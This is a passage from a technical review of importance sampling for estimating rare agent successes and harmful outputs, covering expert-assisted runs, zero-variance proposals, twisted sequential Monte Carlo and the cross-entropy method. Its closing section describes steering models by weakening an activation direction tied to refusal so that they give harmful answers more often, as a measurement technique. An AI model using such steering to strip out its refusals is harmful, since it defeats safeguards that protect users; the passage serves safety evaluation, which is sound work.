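K has cancelled. Each aᵢ comes from the unaided policy, so the right-hand side averages to E_p[g(a)V(a)], the probability that the unaided agent takes an acceptable step here and then succeeds through acceptable steps. When K = 0, both the contribution and the sum are zero. Applying the argument to the last step of the run, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start gives

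E[Π (Kₜ/N) × success] = P(the unaided agent succeeds through acceptable steps only).

The tools need no correction here either. The right-hand side is at most μ, and it equals μ if the expert accepts every step from which the agent could still succeed.

The argument is a special case of a result by Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2015) in *Nested Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*. They draw one item from a set of weighted samples, with probability proportional to its weight, and attach the set's mean weight to it. They prove that averages computed from such pairs are unbiased. When every weight is 0 or 1, the mean weight is K/N.

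K/N is an estimate of p/q, not the exact ratio. If the agent writes an acceptable continuation with probability m, the exact ratio for the picked continuation is

m / (1 − (1 − m)^N),

where the denominator is the probability that at least one of the N samples is acceptable. The evaluator doesn't know m, but the average of K/N over cases with K ≥ 1 is exactly this ratio.

Unlike the token-ratio weights for hints, this method doesn't use token probabilities, so an evaluator can apply it to a commercial model whose developer doesn't reveal them. The evaluator only needs to be able to sample several continuations from the same history. Removing duplicates, as the DeepMind team did, would distort K/N. If nine of ten samples are the same good command and the tenth is useless, K/N is 0.9, but it would be 0.5 with duplicates removed.

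### A worked example

Suppose a run has three steps and the evaluator samples ten continuations at each. The expert accepts two continuations at step 1, five at step 2 and all ten at step 3. The first acceptable continuation is third on the ranked list at step 1 and first at the other two steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable continuations | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | |
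| Factor K/N | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rank of the first acceptable one | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Factor 1/(i(i + 1)) | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/48 ≈ 0.021 |

Step 3 was trivial and has a factor of 1. If the run succeeds, it contributes 0.1, whereas expert best-of-N would give 0.021. Three more runs might contribute 0.24, 0.06 and 0, with the 0 coming from a run that ended because none of its first ten continuations was acceptable. The estimate from the four runs is (0.1 + 0.24 + 0.06 + 0)/4 = 0.1.

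Dropping the runs with K = 0 can make the estimate much too high. Suppose the agent writes an acceptable first message only once in 100 attempts. With ten samples, about 90% of runs have K = 0 and end there, and in the others K/N is at least 0.1. The average of K/N over the remaining runs would be about 0.105, ten times too high. After three such steps, the estimate would be more than a thousand times too high.

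With a larger N, meaning more continuations sampled per step, more runs reach the end. Suppose a task has three steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right, so its unaided success rate is one in a million. With 100 continuations per step, about a quarter of the runs reach the end, and each run takes at most 300 messages. If all acceptable continuations are equally good, 28 runs bring the relative error down to about 50%. Plain sampling would need 4 million runs to do the same. But the expert would have to judge up to 8,400 messages across the 28 runs, which is why Højmark and colleagues consider expert best-of-N far less scalable than the milestone method.

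The evaluator should average the products themselves. Averaging their logarithms would give the geometric mean, which is too low an estimate whenever the products differ. Physicists meet the same problem when they estimate the free energy of a polymer, which depends on the logarithm of an average weight. According to *Determination of the exponent gamma for SAWs on the two-dimensional Manhattan lattice*, the average weight is unbiased, but the free energy estimates are systematically too small.

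### The Rosenbluth method

The correction has a precedent in Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth's 1950s simulations of polymers, which are long chain molecules. A simple model of a polymer is a self-avoiding walk, a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice. The obvious way to generate one is to step to a random neighbouring point each time and discard the walk if it revisits a point. Prellberg (2012), in *From Rosenbluth Sampling to PERM*, started a million walks this way on a square grid, and none grew beyond 35 steps.

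The Rosenbluth method chooses uniformly among the free neighbours and multiplies the weight of the walk by their number. This makes walks of a few hundred steps possible. If a walk gets trapped, with no free neighbour left, its weight is zero, like the weight of an expert run with K = 0.

*Parallel PERM* (Campbell and Janse van Rensburg, 2020) gives a short proof that the average weight equals the number of self-avoiding walks of that length. The weight of a walk is 1 divided by its probability, so each walk adds 1 to the average. For three steps on a square grid, every walk has weight 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, so there are 36 self-avoiding walks. There are 4³ = 64 three-step paths in total, so a random path avoids itself with probability 36/64 = 4/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, which is a product of K/N factors with N = 4.

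On the grid, N counts every possible step, while an agent's ten continuations are a random sample from a vast number. *Efficient configurational-bias Monte-Carlo simulations of chain molecules with `swarms' of trial configurations* (2017) describes a polymer simulation method that also uses random samples. For each new unit of the chain, the program generates several random positions and picks one at random, with lower-energy positions more likely to be picked.

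### Scores in place of yes or no

An expert can express preferences in the same way. Suppose the expert gives each continuation a score sᵢ of zero or more, and a computer picks one with probability proportional to its score. The correct factor for the step is

(mean score of the N continuations) / (score of the picked continuation).

The probability of picking continuation i is sᵢ/Σs, and its factor is Σs/(N sᵢ). Their product is 1/N, so every continuation with a positive score counts equally on average, as it would in unaided sampling. If all scores are 0 or 1, the factor is K/N, where K is the number of continuations that scored 1.

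For example, suppose the expert scores ten continuations, giving two a score of 4, three a score of 1 and five a score of 0. The mean is 1.1. The computer picks one of the two continuations that scored 4 with probability 8/11, and the factor is 1.1/4 = 0.275. If it picks one of the three that scored 1, the factor is 1.1/1 = 1.1. The average factor is 8/11 × 0.275 + 3/11 × 1.1 = 0.5, the same as K/N for five acceptable continuations out of ten.

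Other random rules also work if the evaluator records c, the rule's probability of picking the chosen continuation from the N on offer. The factor is then 1/(N × c). Ideally, each score would be the unaided agent's chance of eventual success after that continuation, but the estimate is unbiased even with inaccurate scores, as long as no route to success gets a score of zero.

### When the expert always takes the best

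Experts will want to continue with the best option, as they do in the Expert Completion Ratio. K/N is then the wrong factor, because it counts all K acceptable continuations as though each were as good as the one picked.

Suppose that 10% of the agent's continuations at some step are excellent and always lead to success. Another 40% are mediocre and lead to success one time in ten, and the rest always fail. The true success rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. An expert who sees ten samples finds at least one excellent continuation 65% of the time and takes it. The average of K/N × success is then 0.36, which is 2.6 times the true rate. If a task has five such steps, and a mediocre choice at each leaves a one-in-ten chance of continuing, the estimate is more than a hundred times the true rate.

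Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution for this way of choosing. The best of n samples is a given text with probability

Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ,

where F is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than that text, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the example, the expert picks an excellent continuation with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so the correct factor is 0.1/0.65 = 0.15. K/N averages 0.53 in the same cases. But computing 0.15 requires knowing that the agent writes an excellent continuation 10% of the time, and ten samples give only a rough idea of that.

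An expert who always takes the best continuation can use 1/N as the factor. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on average, because it counts only one of the N continuations and treats the others as failures. In the example, it is 0.07 instead of 0.14. On trivial steps, 1/N is even worse than the DeepMind team's factor, because each such step divides the estimate by N. An expert can avoid both errors by picking at random and giving the excellent continuations high scores.

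### When the expert rejects steps the agent could recover from

An agent may mistype a command, read the error message and correct itself. If the expert rejects the mistyped command, the estimate leaves out every success that includes it. Suppose the agent makes such a mistake in 30% of its messages and always recovers. Its true success rate is 100%, but K/N averages 0.7 at each step, so over ten steps the estimate falls to 2.8%.

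The Expert Completion Ratio treats rejected messages as ones that could never lead to success, as its developers acknowledged. This would help explain why most of their estimates were too low, even though taking the best continuation tends to raise them.

How many successes an expert would miss by rejecting erroneous steps depends on how often the agent recovers from them. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model looked for explicit errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of tool use. It found errors in 79% of the runs on one and 96% on the other. The agent later recovered from 19% of the erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that had any. If the 14% holds on both benchmarks, about 12% of all runs contain no error, and in another 12% the agent corrects every error it makes. An expert who rejected all erroneous steps would then lose about half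 of the runs that end without an uncorrected error.

Recovery is more common when the environment reports the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival benchmark, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. For example, every agent that tried to build on an invalid site later started a project on a valid one. The agents had more trouble with details that no error message mentioned. An expert should therefore be slow to reject a command just because it will produce an error message.

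Inconsistent judgement also lowers the estimate. If the expert overlooks each good continuation 20% of the time, the estimate is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, which reduces it to about a tenth after ten steps. Accepting a bad continuation causes no bias. The run will probably fail and count as zero, as it should, and the only loss is the effort spent on the run.

Even a careful expert will accept some bad steps, because the damage often becomes visible much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

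When in doubt, the expert can give a continuation a low score instead of zero. If a mistyped command gets a score of 1 and a clean one gets 10, the computer rarely picks the mistyped command, and when it does, a larger factor corrects for how rarely it is picked. If all N continuations look bad, the expert can give them equal scores. The factor is then 1, and the run continues as it would have unaided instead of ending with K = 0.

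The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues has a similar safeguard. It sorts partial outputs into groups by how promising they look and keeps some samples in every group, so the estimate is unbiased even if the sorting is bad, though bad sorting makes it less precise. In a test on a toxic ending to a children's story, with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000, random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of repetitions. This fell to between 3% and 9% when the early groups were based on the model's internal activations.

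## The ideal form of help: the zero-variance proposal

Any help that leaves every route to success open gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimates vary far more from one set of runs to the next with some kinds of help than with others. In theory, an assisted policy called the zero-variance proposal, q*, reduces this variation to zero. It is the unaided policy conditioned on success, meaning that the agent behaves as it does in the unaided runs that succeed. No evaluator can provide this help exactly, but it shows what a helper should aim for.

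### Why one run would be enough

The zero-variance proposal gives each trajectory the probability

q*(τ) = p(τ) s(τ) / μ.

Failed runs have s(τ) = 0, so they never occur. Dividing by μ makes the probabilities add up to 1, because μ is the sum of p(τ)s(τ) over all trajectories. Every run from q* therefore succeeds, and its importance weight is

w(τ) = p(τ)/q*(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ)/μ) = μ.

Since each run contributes exactly μ, a single run gives the right answer and further runs only repeat it.

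In the die example, the zero-variance proposal for eight sixes is a die that always shows six. Every series succeeds and has weight (1/6)⁸, the true probability of success. If eight ones also count as a success, the ideal die shows a six or a one on the first roll, with equal probability, and then repeats that number seven times. Each of these two series has probability 1/2 and weight 2 × (1/6)⁸, which is again the true probability of success. No fixed loading can do this, because the right loading for the later rolls depends on the first. A die that shows six or one with equal probability on every roll produces eight equal numbers in only one series out of 128 on average.

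Yang and colleagues point out that q* raises the probability of every successful run by the same factor, 1/μ, so successful runs keep their relative frequencies. If the unaided agent breaks in through a weak password three times as often as through a stolen key, the ideally assisted agent does too.

An evaluator can draw a run from q* by running the unaided agent until it succeeds and keeping only the successful run. But this takes 1/μ runs on average, and importance sampling is meant to avoid needing that many. The evaluator also can't compute μ from the successful run's record, because the formula for q*(τ) contains μ.

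### The ideal help at each token

A helper has to act while the run is still in progress. Let V(H) be the success-to-go, the probability that the unaided agent will eventually succeed given the history H so far. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of the next token v is

q*(v | H) = p(v | H) × V(Hv) / V(H),

where Hv is the history with v added. A token that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely, and one that makes success impossible never appears. Suppose the success-to-go is 1%, and that a certain token, which the unaided agent writes 10% of the time, would raise it to 4%. The ideally assisted agent writes that token 40% of the time.

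Multiplying these probabilities along a whole run gives q*(τ). Each intermediate success-to-go appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the success-to-go values cancel except for the last divided by the first. The last is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and the first is μ.

Mathematicians call this rule the Doob h-transform, where h is the success-to-go. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states it for language models whose output must obey a formal grammar, where success means the finished text is valid. It compares the rule with hard masking, which forbids tokens that would break the grammar and leaves the others in their original proportions. Hard masking distorts the distribution because a permitted token may still be unlikely to lead to valid text. An expert who only accepts or rejects continuations causes a similar distortion, while one who scores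 many continuations by success-to-go comes close to q*.

For an agent, the trajectory also includes the tools' responses, so q* changes their probabilities by the same rule. A helper who influences only the model can't change those probabilities. If success depends on a server that is online half the time, half the runs fail even with the best possible help. Each success then contributes 2μ and each failure contributes 0, so some variance remains.

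### The circularity, and what a rough guess can do

To apply the rule, the helper must know the success-to-go after every possible token. But the success-to-go at the start of the run is μ, the number the evaluator wants to find. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) calls the ideal proposal "somewhat useless" for this reason.

Yang and colleagues consider two ways round the problem. The helper could compute the success-to-go from the equation

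V(H) = Σ p(v | H) V(Hv),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, but this means working back from every possible ending. The helper could also train a model to predict the success-to-go from unaided runs, but only one run in 1/μ would contain a success to learn from.

However, the helper needs only relative values. At each step, the products p(v | H)V(Hv) are rescaled to add up to 1, so multiplying every V(Hv) by the same number doesn't change the resulting probabilities. An expert who can't tell whether a plan works once in a thousand attempts or once in a million may still judge that it is fifty times as promising as another. If all such comparisons were exactly right, the weight of the first run would equal μ, even though nobody knew μ beforehand.

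Wrong comparisons don't bias the estimate, but they make it less precise, by an amount that depends on the problem. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, simulated machines whose components fail and get repaired. In one example, a machine had twelve components of each of three types and broke down when fewer than two of any type still worked. The probability of a breakdown before all the components were working again was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸. They approximated the probability of an eventual breakdown by the total probability of the three most direct paths to one. At the start this approximation was eleven times too low, but the importance sampling estimate was still 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸. Two earlier methods that didn't try to imitate the zero-variance proposal gave about 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁵.

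The guess worked because a few paths account for much of the breakdown probability in such machines. An agent's success probability is spread over far too many wordings for a few texts to account for much of it, as the tiny likelihoods of golden solutions show. A useful guess for an agent must therefore be about plans and situations rather than exact texts.

### An agent with two plans

Suppose an agent first chooses between two plans. It picks plan A 90% of the time, and 1 in 1,000 of those runs succeeds. It picks plan B 10% of the time, and 1 in 20 of those runs succeeds.

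| | Plan A | Plan B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the unaided agent picks the plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Success-to-go after picking it | 0.001 | 0.05 | |
| Contribution to μ | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.0059 |
| Share of all successes | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The ideal helper steers the agent to plan B about 85% of the time, because 85% of the unaided agent's successes come from plan B. In the other 15% of runs, the helper lets the agent follow plan A and helps it to succeed there. All successes then have the same weight:

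- plan A: (0.9/0.1525) × 0.001 = 0.0059;
- plan B: (0.1/0.8475) × 0.05 = 0.0059.

An expert would probably choose plan B every time, since it is fifty times as likely to work. If the help is otherwise ideal, every run then succeeds with a weight of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. All the weights are equal, but the estimate is 15% too low because no run uses plan A. Similarly, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that always choosing the token with the highest success-to-go does not produce samples from the ideal distribution.

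The error can be much larger than 15%. Suppose the expert knows a plan C that always works, but the unaided agent would think of it only once in a million runs. Plan C contributes 0.000001 to the success rate, so the ideal helper would suggest it in about one run out of 6,000. An expert who suggests it every time gets an estimate of one in a million, nearly 6,000 times too low. Ideal help leads the agent to succeed in the same ways it would unaided, and in the same proportions, even if those ways look clumsy to an expert.

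Choosing plan B 85% of the time is optimal only if the ideal help continues to the end of the run. Suppose the helper steers the agent to plan B 85% of the time and then leaves it alone. Successes become more frequent, but the rare successes by plan A now have a weight of 5.9. These two effects cancel, so the estimate is exactly as imprecise as with plain sampling. When help stops after the choice of plan, the best probability for each plan is proportional to its unaided probability times the square root of the agent's unaided chance of success after choosing it. Plan B should then be chosen 44% of the time, which reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 2.3.

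### Two sources of variance

Imperfect help can go wrong in two ways: the assisted agent may still fail too often, or its successes may have very unequal weights. Yang and colleagues separate the two effects. Let r be the success rate of the assisted runs and q_S the distribution of the successful ones. The variance of an estimate from N assisted runs is

Var = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² is the average of (q*/q_S − 1)² over successful assisted runs. They call (1 − r)/r the event scarcity and χ²/r the weight dispersion.

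The formula follows from writing the weight of a successful run in terms of q*. For such a run, p = μq* and q = r q_S, so

w = (μ/r) × (q*/q_S).

The average weight of the successful runs is therefore μ/r, and χ² is the variance of their weights divided by the square of that average.

Event scarcity depends only on the assisted agent's success rate, falling from 99 at a rate of 1% to 1 at 50% and zero at 100%. Weight dispersion depends mainly on how much the assisted agent's mix of successes differs from the unaided agent's. If the mixes are the same, all the weights are equal and the dispersion is zero. This happens when the agent gets no help, in which case r = μ and the formula reduces to Owen's expression for plain sampling.

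Strong help can reduce the scarcity while increasing the dispersion. The next table applies the formula to the two-plan agent, assuming all successes by the same plan have equal weights.

| Help | Assisted success rate | Successes that use plan B | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59% | 85% | 168 | 0 | about 16,800 |
| Moderate | 20% | 70% | 4 | 0.5 | about 450 |
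| Strong | 90% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 25.5 | about 2,600 |
| Ideal | 100% | 85% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strongly helped agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, against 20% with moderate help, yet the evaluator needs almost six times as many runs because plan A now produces fewer than one success in 1,000. Each of those successes has a weight of 1, while a success by plan B has a weight of 0.0056. In a set of 450 runs, plan A has a two-thirds chance of never succeeding. The estimate is then close to 0.005, and the evaluator can't tell from the observed weights that a route is missing.

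Covering several routes at once is also harder in practice. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 Small would write the words "the", "was" and "connect" within ten tokens, using an altered copy of the model as the proposal. When the words had to appear in that order, 1,152 samples were enough to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. When any order counted, they needed 4,096 samples, even though the event was three times as common. They attribute the difference to the altered copy having to cover several orderings.

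### Tilting the distribution by a score

One way to approximate q* without an expert is to replace the yes-or-no factor s(τ) with a smoothly varying function of a score φ(τ). Exponential tilting uses the proposal

q_λ(τ) = p(τ) × exp(−λφ(τ)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores. If the score is the number of milestones an agent has passed, λ = −2.3 makes a run about ten times as likely for each additional milestone.

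Dorman and colleagues applied exponential tilting to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and studied continuations of up to 100 tokens. One of their scores was the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. A high index is undesirable when a model writes for children.

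The score depends on the finished text, so the model can't sample from q_λ one token at a time. Dorman and colleagues instead took a complete continuation, cut it at a random point and had the original model write a new ending. They accepted or rejected the new version with a probability that depended on its score, and repeated this many thousands of times. In the long run, the accepted texts follow the tilted distribution. They used ten strengths of tilt in each direction, then combined about 7 million tilted samples with 200,000 ordinary ones.

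For comparison, the researchers drew about 4 million ordinary samples, which used roughly as many tokens as the tilted samples (400 million). The ordinary samples stayed within the range of readability found in the training data. The tilted samples went well beyond that range and gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could reach. The estimates for the rarest texts are probably right only to the order of magnitude, since some changed by almost 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps.

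Many of the texts with extreme scores were very repetitive. One introduces a friend named "Trurururu" and soon is only the syllable "ru" repeated. No person would write this, but the model gives it a fairly high probability. An expert asked to help the model write something hard to read would more likely have suggested scholarly vocabulary, and would have missed repetition, which is how the model itself often reached extreme scores.

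Exponential tilting needs no examples of success, but it does need a score that distinguishes better failures from worse ones, since a score that is zero for every failed run cannot guide the sampler. Dorman and colleagues suggest building such scores from expert knowledge or reward models, which are trained to rate outputs. With an agent, the evaluator would also have to restore the tools to their state at each cut.

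Yang and colleagues tested the method by estimating known probabilities that a particular token would appear in ten tokens of text generated by GPT-2 Small. The score was the average log-probability that the model gave to that token as it generated the text. For a token that appears in one text out of 1,600, the estimate was within 3% of the true probability. For a token that appears in one out of 87,000, it was 35% too low, and the tilt had made that token only about six times as frequent. The other three tokens had probabilities below one in 500,000. None of the 128,000 texts contained the token, so the estimates were zero. Yang and colleagues used the same tilt strengths for all five tokens, and stronger tilts might have given better estimates for the rarest.

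### Learning the success-to-go

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo approximates the success-to-go itself. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to compute a "twist" ψ(H), an estimate of the success-to-go up to a constant factor. They then use it to guide K partial texts that grow in parallel. The procedure at each step is:

1. Add one token to each partial text, drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give each text the weight [p(v | H)/q(v | H)] × [ψ(Hv)/ψ(H)].
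3. Draw K texts from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and others disappear.

At the last step, actual success replaces the twist in the numerator. The estimate of μ is the product of the average weights from all the steps, with ψ set to 1 at the start. It resembles the product of K/N factors for expert choice and is also unbiased, even if the twists are inaccurate.

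If the proposal is the original model, the twists affect only which texts survive. Zhao and colleagues get better results by also using the twists to choose tokens, with probabilities proportional to p(v | H)ψ(Hv). If the twists were exact, this would be the zero-variance proposal. All the texts would have equal weights at every step, so drawing survivors would serve no purpose.

They tested the method on a larger TinyStories model, with a toxic story as the rare event. A story counted as toxic if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic, and ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Samples drawn from the original model without selection along the way generally contained no toxic stories. Adding selection by the learned twists gave accurate estimates, given enough samples. When the twists also guided the choice of tokens, the same accuracy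 took orders of magnitude fewer samples, and selection made no further difference.

To check this accuracy, Zhao and colleagues bracketed log μ between two estimates. The logarithm of an importance sampling estimate is on average too low. If one of the samples is drawn from q* itself, the logarithm is on average too high. When the two averages are close to each other, both are close to log μ. But a draw from q* is an unaided success, so an evaluator who has never seen one can compute only the lower estimate.

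Training the twists also requires successes. The network learns to give high values to the beginnings of successful texts and lower values to the beginnings of texts that its current twists favour. Zhao and colleagues can take these successful texts from ordinary sampling, if it produces any, or use weighted samples from the partly trained method, as they did for the toxic stories. In a second test on toxic stories, they replaced the 99% threshold with the classifier's probability of toxicity, so the network could learn even from mildly toxic stories. An agent's task is often scored only as pass or fail, and Yang and colleagues object that finding the first successes is then itself a rare-event problem. Assisted runs could supply those first successes, because a reweighted success is an approximate sample from q*.

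Yang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no successes. They scored each partial text by generating 20 two-token continuations and averaging the log-probability of the target token, instead of learning twists. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, this version was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated selection had filled the sample with copies of a few high-scoring beginnings and eliminated most other routes to the event.

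## Fitting the help with the cross-entropy method

Most forms of help have settings that the evaluator can change, such as which hint the agent gets and for how long. The cross-entropy method uses the results of earlier assisted runs to choose settings that bring the help closer to the zero-variance proposal q*, which no evaluator can provide exactly. The method grew out of Reuven Rubinstein's work on rare-event simulation in the late 1990s.

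### From q* to a weighted likelihood

Let v stand for all the settings together, and q_v for the assisted policy with those settings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q_v is from q*:

D = Σ q*(τ) log [q*(τ)/q_v(τ)].

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, look for the settings that make it as small as possible. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

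D = Σ q*(τ) log q*(τ) − Σ q*(τ) log q_v(τ).

The first sum doesn't depend on v, so the best settings are those that make the second sum as large as possible. Since q*(τ) = p(τ)s(τ)/μ, the second sum equals

(1/μ) × E_p[s(τ) log q_v(τ)].

The unknown μ now only multiplies the whole expression by a constant, so it doesn't affect which settings are best. The evaluator can therefore look for the settings closest to q* without knowing μ.

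The average under p is still out of reach, because unaided runs almost never succeed, but a change of measure solves this too. If the evaluator has already drawn runs τ₁, …, τ_N with some initial help q₀, the best settings are approximately those that maximise

Σ w(τᵢ) s(τᵢ) log q_v(τᵢ), where w(τᵢ) = p(τᵢ)/q₀(τᵢ).

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that failed runs contribute nothing and each success counts in proportion to its importance weight. Only the last factor depends on v, so the evaluator can compare settings by having the model score the existing successes under each one, without new runs. The tools' response probabilities add the same amount to log q_v(τᵢ) for every v, so the evaluator can leave them out.

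A more direct approach is to minimise the variance of the estimate. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002), in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*, point out that this is harder because a search can get stuck at settings that are only locally best. The cross-entropy problem is usually better behaved and sometimes has an exact solution. They expect the two answers to get closer as the event becomes rarer. They argue that if one setting makes every successful outcome at least as likely as any other setting does, it is the best by both standards.

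The cross-entropy method is reliable only if some available setting brings the whole of q_v close to q*, and there may be no such setting when an agent has several routes to success. For example, if the evaluator can influence only which plan the two-plan agent chooses, the method steers the agent to plan B 85% of the time, which is plan B's share of the unaided successes. The earlier calculation showed that this is no better than plain sampling, and that the variance is lowest when the agent chooses plan B 44% of the time.

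### Intermediate thresholds

The initial help has to produce some successes, or the sum has no terms. If the event is that a score S reaches a limit γ, the method can approach it in stages. The algorithm of de Boer and colleagues is:

1. Start with the original distribution p as the proposal.
2. Draw N samples from the current proposal and rank them by score. Set the threshold at the score that the top 1–10% of samples reach, or at γ if that is lower.
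3. Fit new settings to the samples that reach the threshold, weighting each by p/q for the current proposal.
4. If the threshold was below γ, return to step 2 with the new settings.
5. Otherwise, draw a new sample from the final proposal and estimate the probability from it.

One test of the method used a network of five connections with random lengths. The rare event was that the shortest path across the network had a length of at least 2, which has a probability of about 1 in 75,000. Over five rounds of 1,000 samples each, the threshold rose from 0.58 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. The fitted proposal raised the average length of the first connection from 0.25 to 1.69 but left that of the third almost unchanged. A final sample of 100,000 gave a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same error.

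The threshold can also stop rising before it reaches γ. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein analyse an event that occurs only if n independent quantities all exceed the same limit, much as a task may require several things to go well. If there are five quantities and each round keeps the top 10% of samples, their formula implies that the threshold never exceeds 0.85 times the original average of each quantity. Keeping only the top 0.5% avoids this, but each round then needs many more samples. Their algorithm adjusts both the fraction kept and the number of samples as it runs.

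A task scored only as pass or fail has no intermediate thresholds. If a hundred runs all fail, they all score 0, so the method cannot select a top 10%. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) describes a variant that replaces the yes-or-no event with a smooth approximation, but this also requires an underlying score. An evaluator may be able to provide one, such as the number of milestones a run has passed. Agents sometimes skip milestones, which would make the fit worse but would not bias the final estimate, because that estimate still counts a run as a success only if it completes the task.

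### Choosing among hints

For an agent that receives hints, v might specify which hint the agent gets, how much it reveals, and after which turn the evaluator withdraws it.

How much a hint gives away can greatly affect how often a model succeeds. In *HIPO*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginnings of correct solutions to mathematics questions. Without help, the model failed 1,060 of the questions in all 16 attempts. With the first half of a solution, that number fell to 553, and the model answered 317 questions correctly every time.

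The evaluator can list a few strengths and withdrawal points and compute the weighted log-likelihood for each combination. Comparing withdrawal points takes hardly any extra work, because one pass over a successful run with the hint and one without it give all the token probabilities needed. To score withdrawal after turn 5, the evaluator adds the log-probabilities with the hint for the first five turns to the log-probabilities without it for the rest.

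A simple formula gives the share of runs for each hint. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein show that when the choice is among fixed options, the best new share for each option is its share of the weighted successes. Suppose an evaluator does 20 runs with each of three hints, and each hint leads to a different route that the agent almost never takes with the other two. The weights are mixture weights.

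| | Hint 1 | Hint 2 | Hint 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Successes | 12 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Weight of each success | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.0036 | |
| Sum of the weights | 0.0024 | 0.012 | 0.0036 | 0.018 |
| Old share | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| New share | 13% | 67% | 20% | 100% |

Hint 1 produced 12 of the 17 successes, but its share falls to 13% because the unaided agent rarely takes that route. Without the weights, its share would have risen to 71%. De Boer and colleagues leave out the weights when they use the method for optimisation, where the aim is to find one good solution rather than to estimate a probability.

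Suppose the success rates and weights in the table are exact, and the evaluator picks a hint at random for each new run. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 820 runs with equal shares, 660 with the new shares, and 550 with the best possible shares (7%, 58% and 35%). The cross-entropy method gives hint 3 too small a share because it ignores how rarely that hint works, and therefore how many runs it takes to see its route at all.

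If several hints could have led to the same run, the evaluator divides the run's weight among them. Suppose the hints have equal shares, and a successful run was four times as likely with hint 2 as with hint 3 and practically impossible with hint 1. Hint 2 then gets 80% of the run's weight and hint 3 gets 20%. The new shares change this division, so the evaluator repeats the calculation on the same runs until the shares settle.

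Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, use a version that automatically removes redundant parts of a mixture. They note that the usual mixtures often have light tails, so they give too little probability to extreme outcomes, which makes fitting slow and unstable when the probability being estimated is very small.

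### Steered models and harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. Their proposal is a steered copy of the model under test. To steer a model, they compare its average internal activations on two sets of texts, such as requests that it should refuse and harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and weakening the activations in that direction makes the model refuse less often. The proposal has three settings:

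- the steering strength, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and 1 removes the direction completely;
- the switch point, at which the original model takes over;
- the mixing proportion, which is the original model's share in the token probabilities up to that point.

They first generated answers, choosing the settings at random for each one. They then used the weighted harmful answers to compare every combination of settings on a grid, and picked the one with the highest weighted log-likelihood. They ran this search on 10% of the queries and used the resulting settings for all of them.

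In the main test, the researchers applied the method to the 313 harmful queries, using Llama-3.1-8B and four other open models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4). Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. For each query, the researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with one from 10,000 plain samples, and most of the pairs agreed closely. Because the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, 500 weighted samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. When a harmful answer is that rare, the chance of seeing even one in 500 plain samples is about 5%.

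Stronger steering produced more harmful answers, but they were less like the original model's, so their weights varied more. On every model tested, the fitted settings gave a smaller error than any other steering strength the researchers tried.

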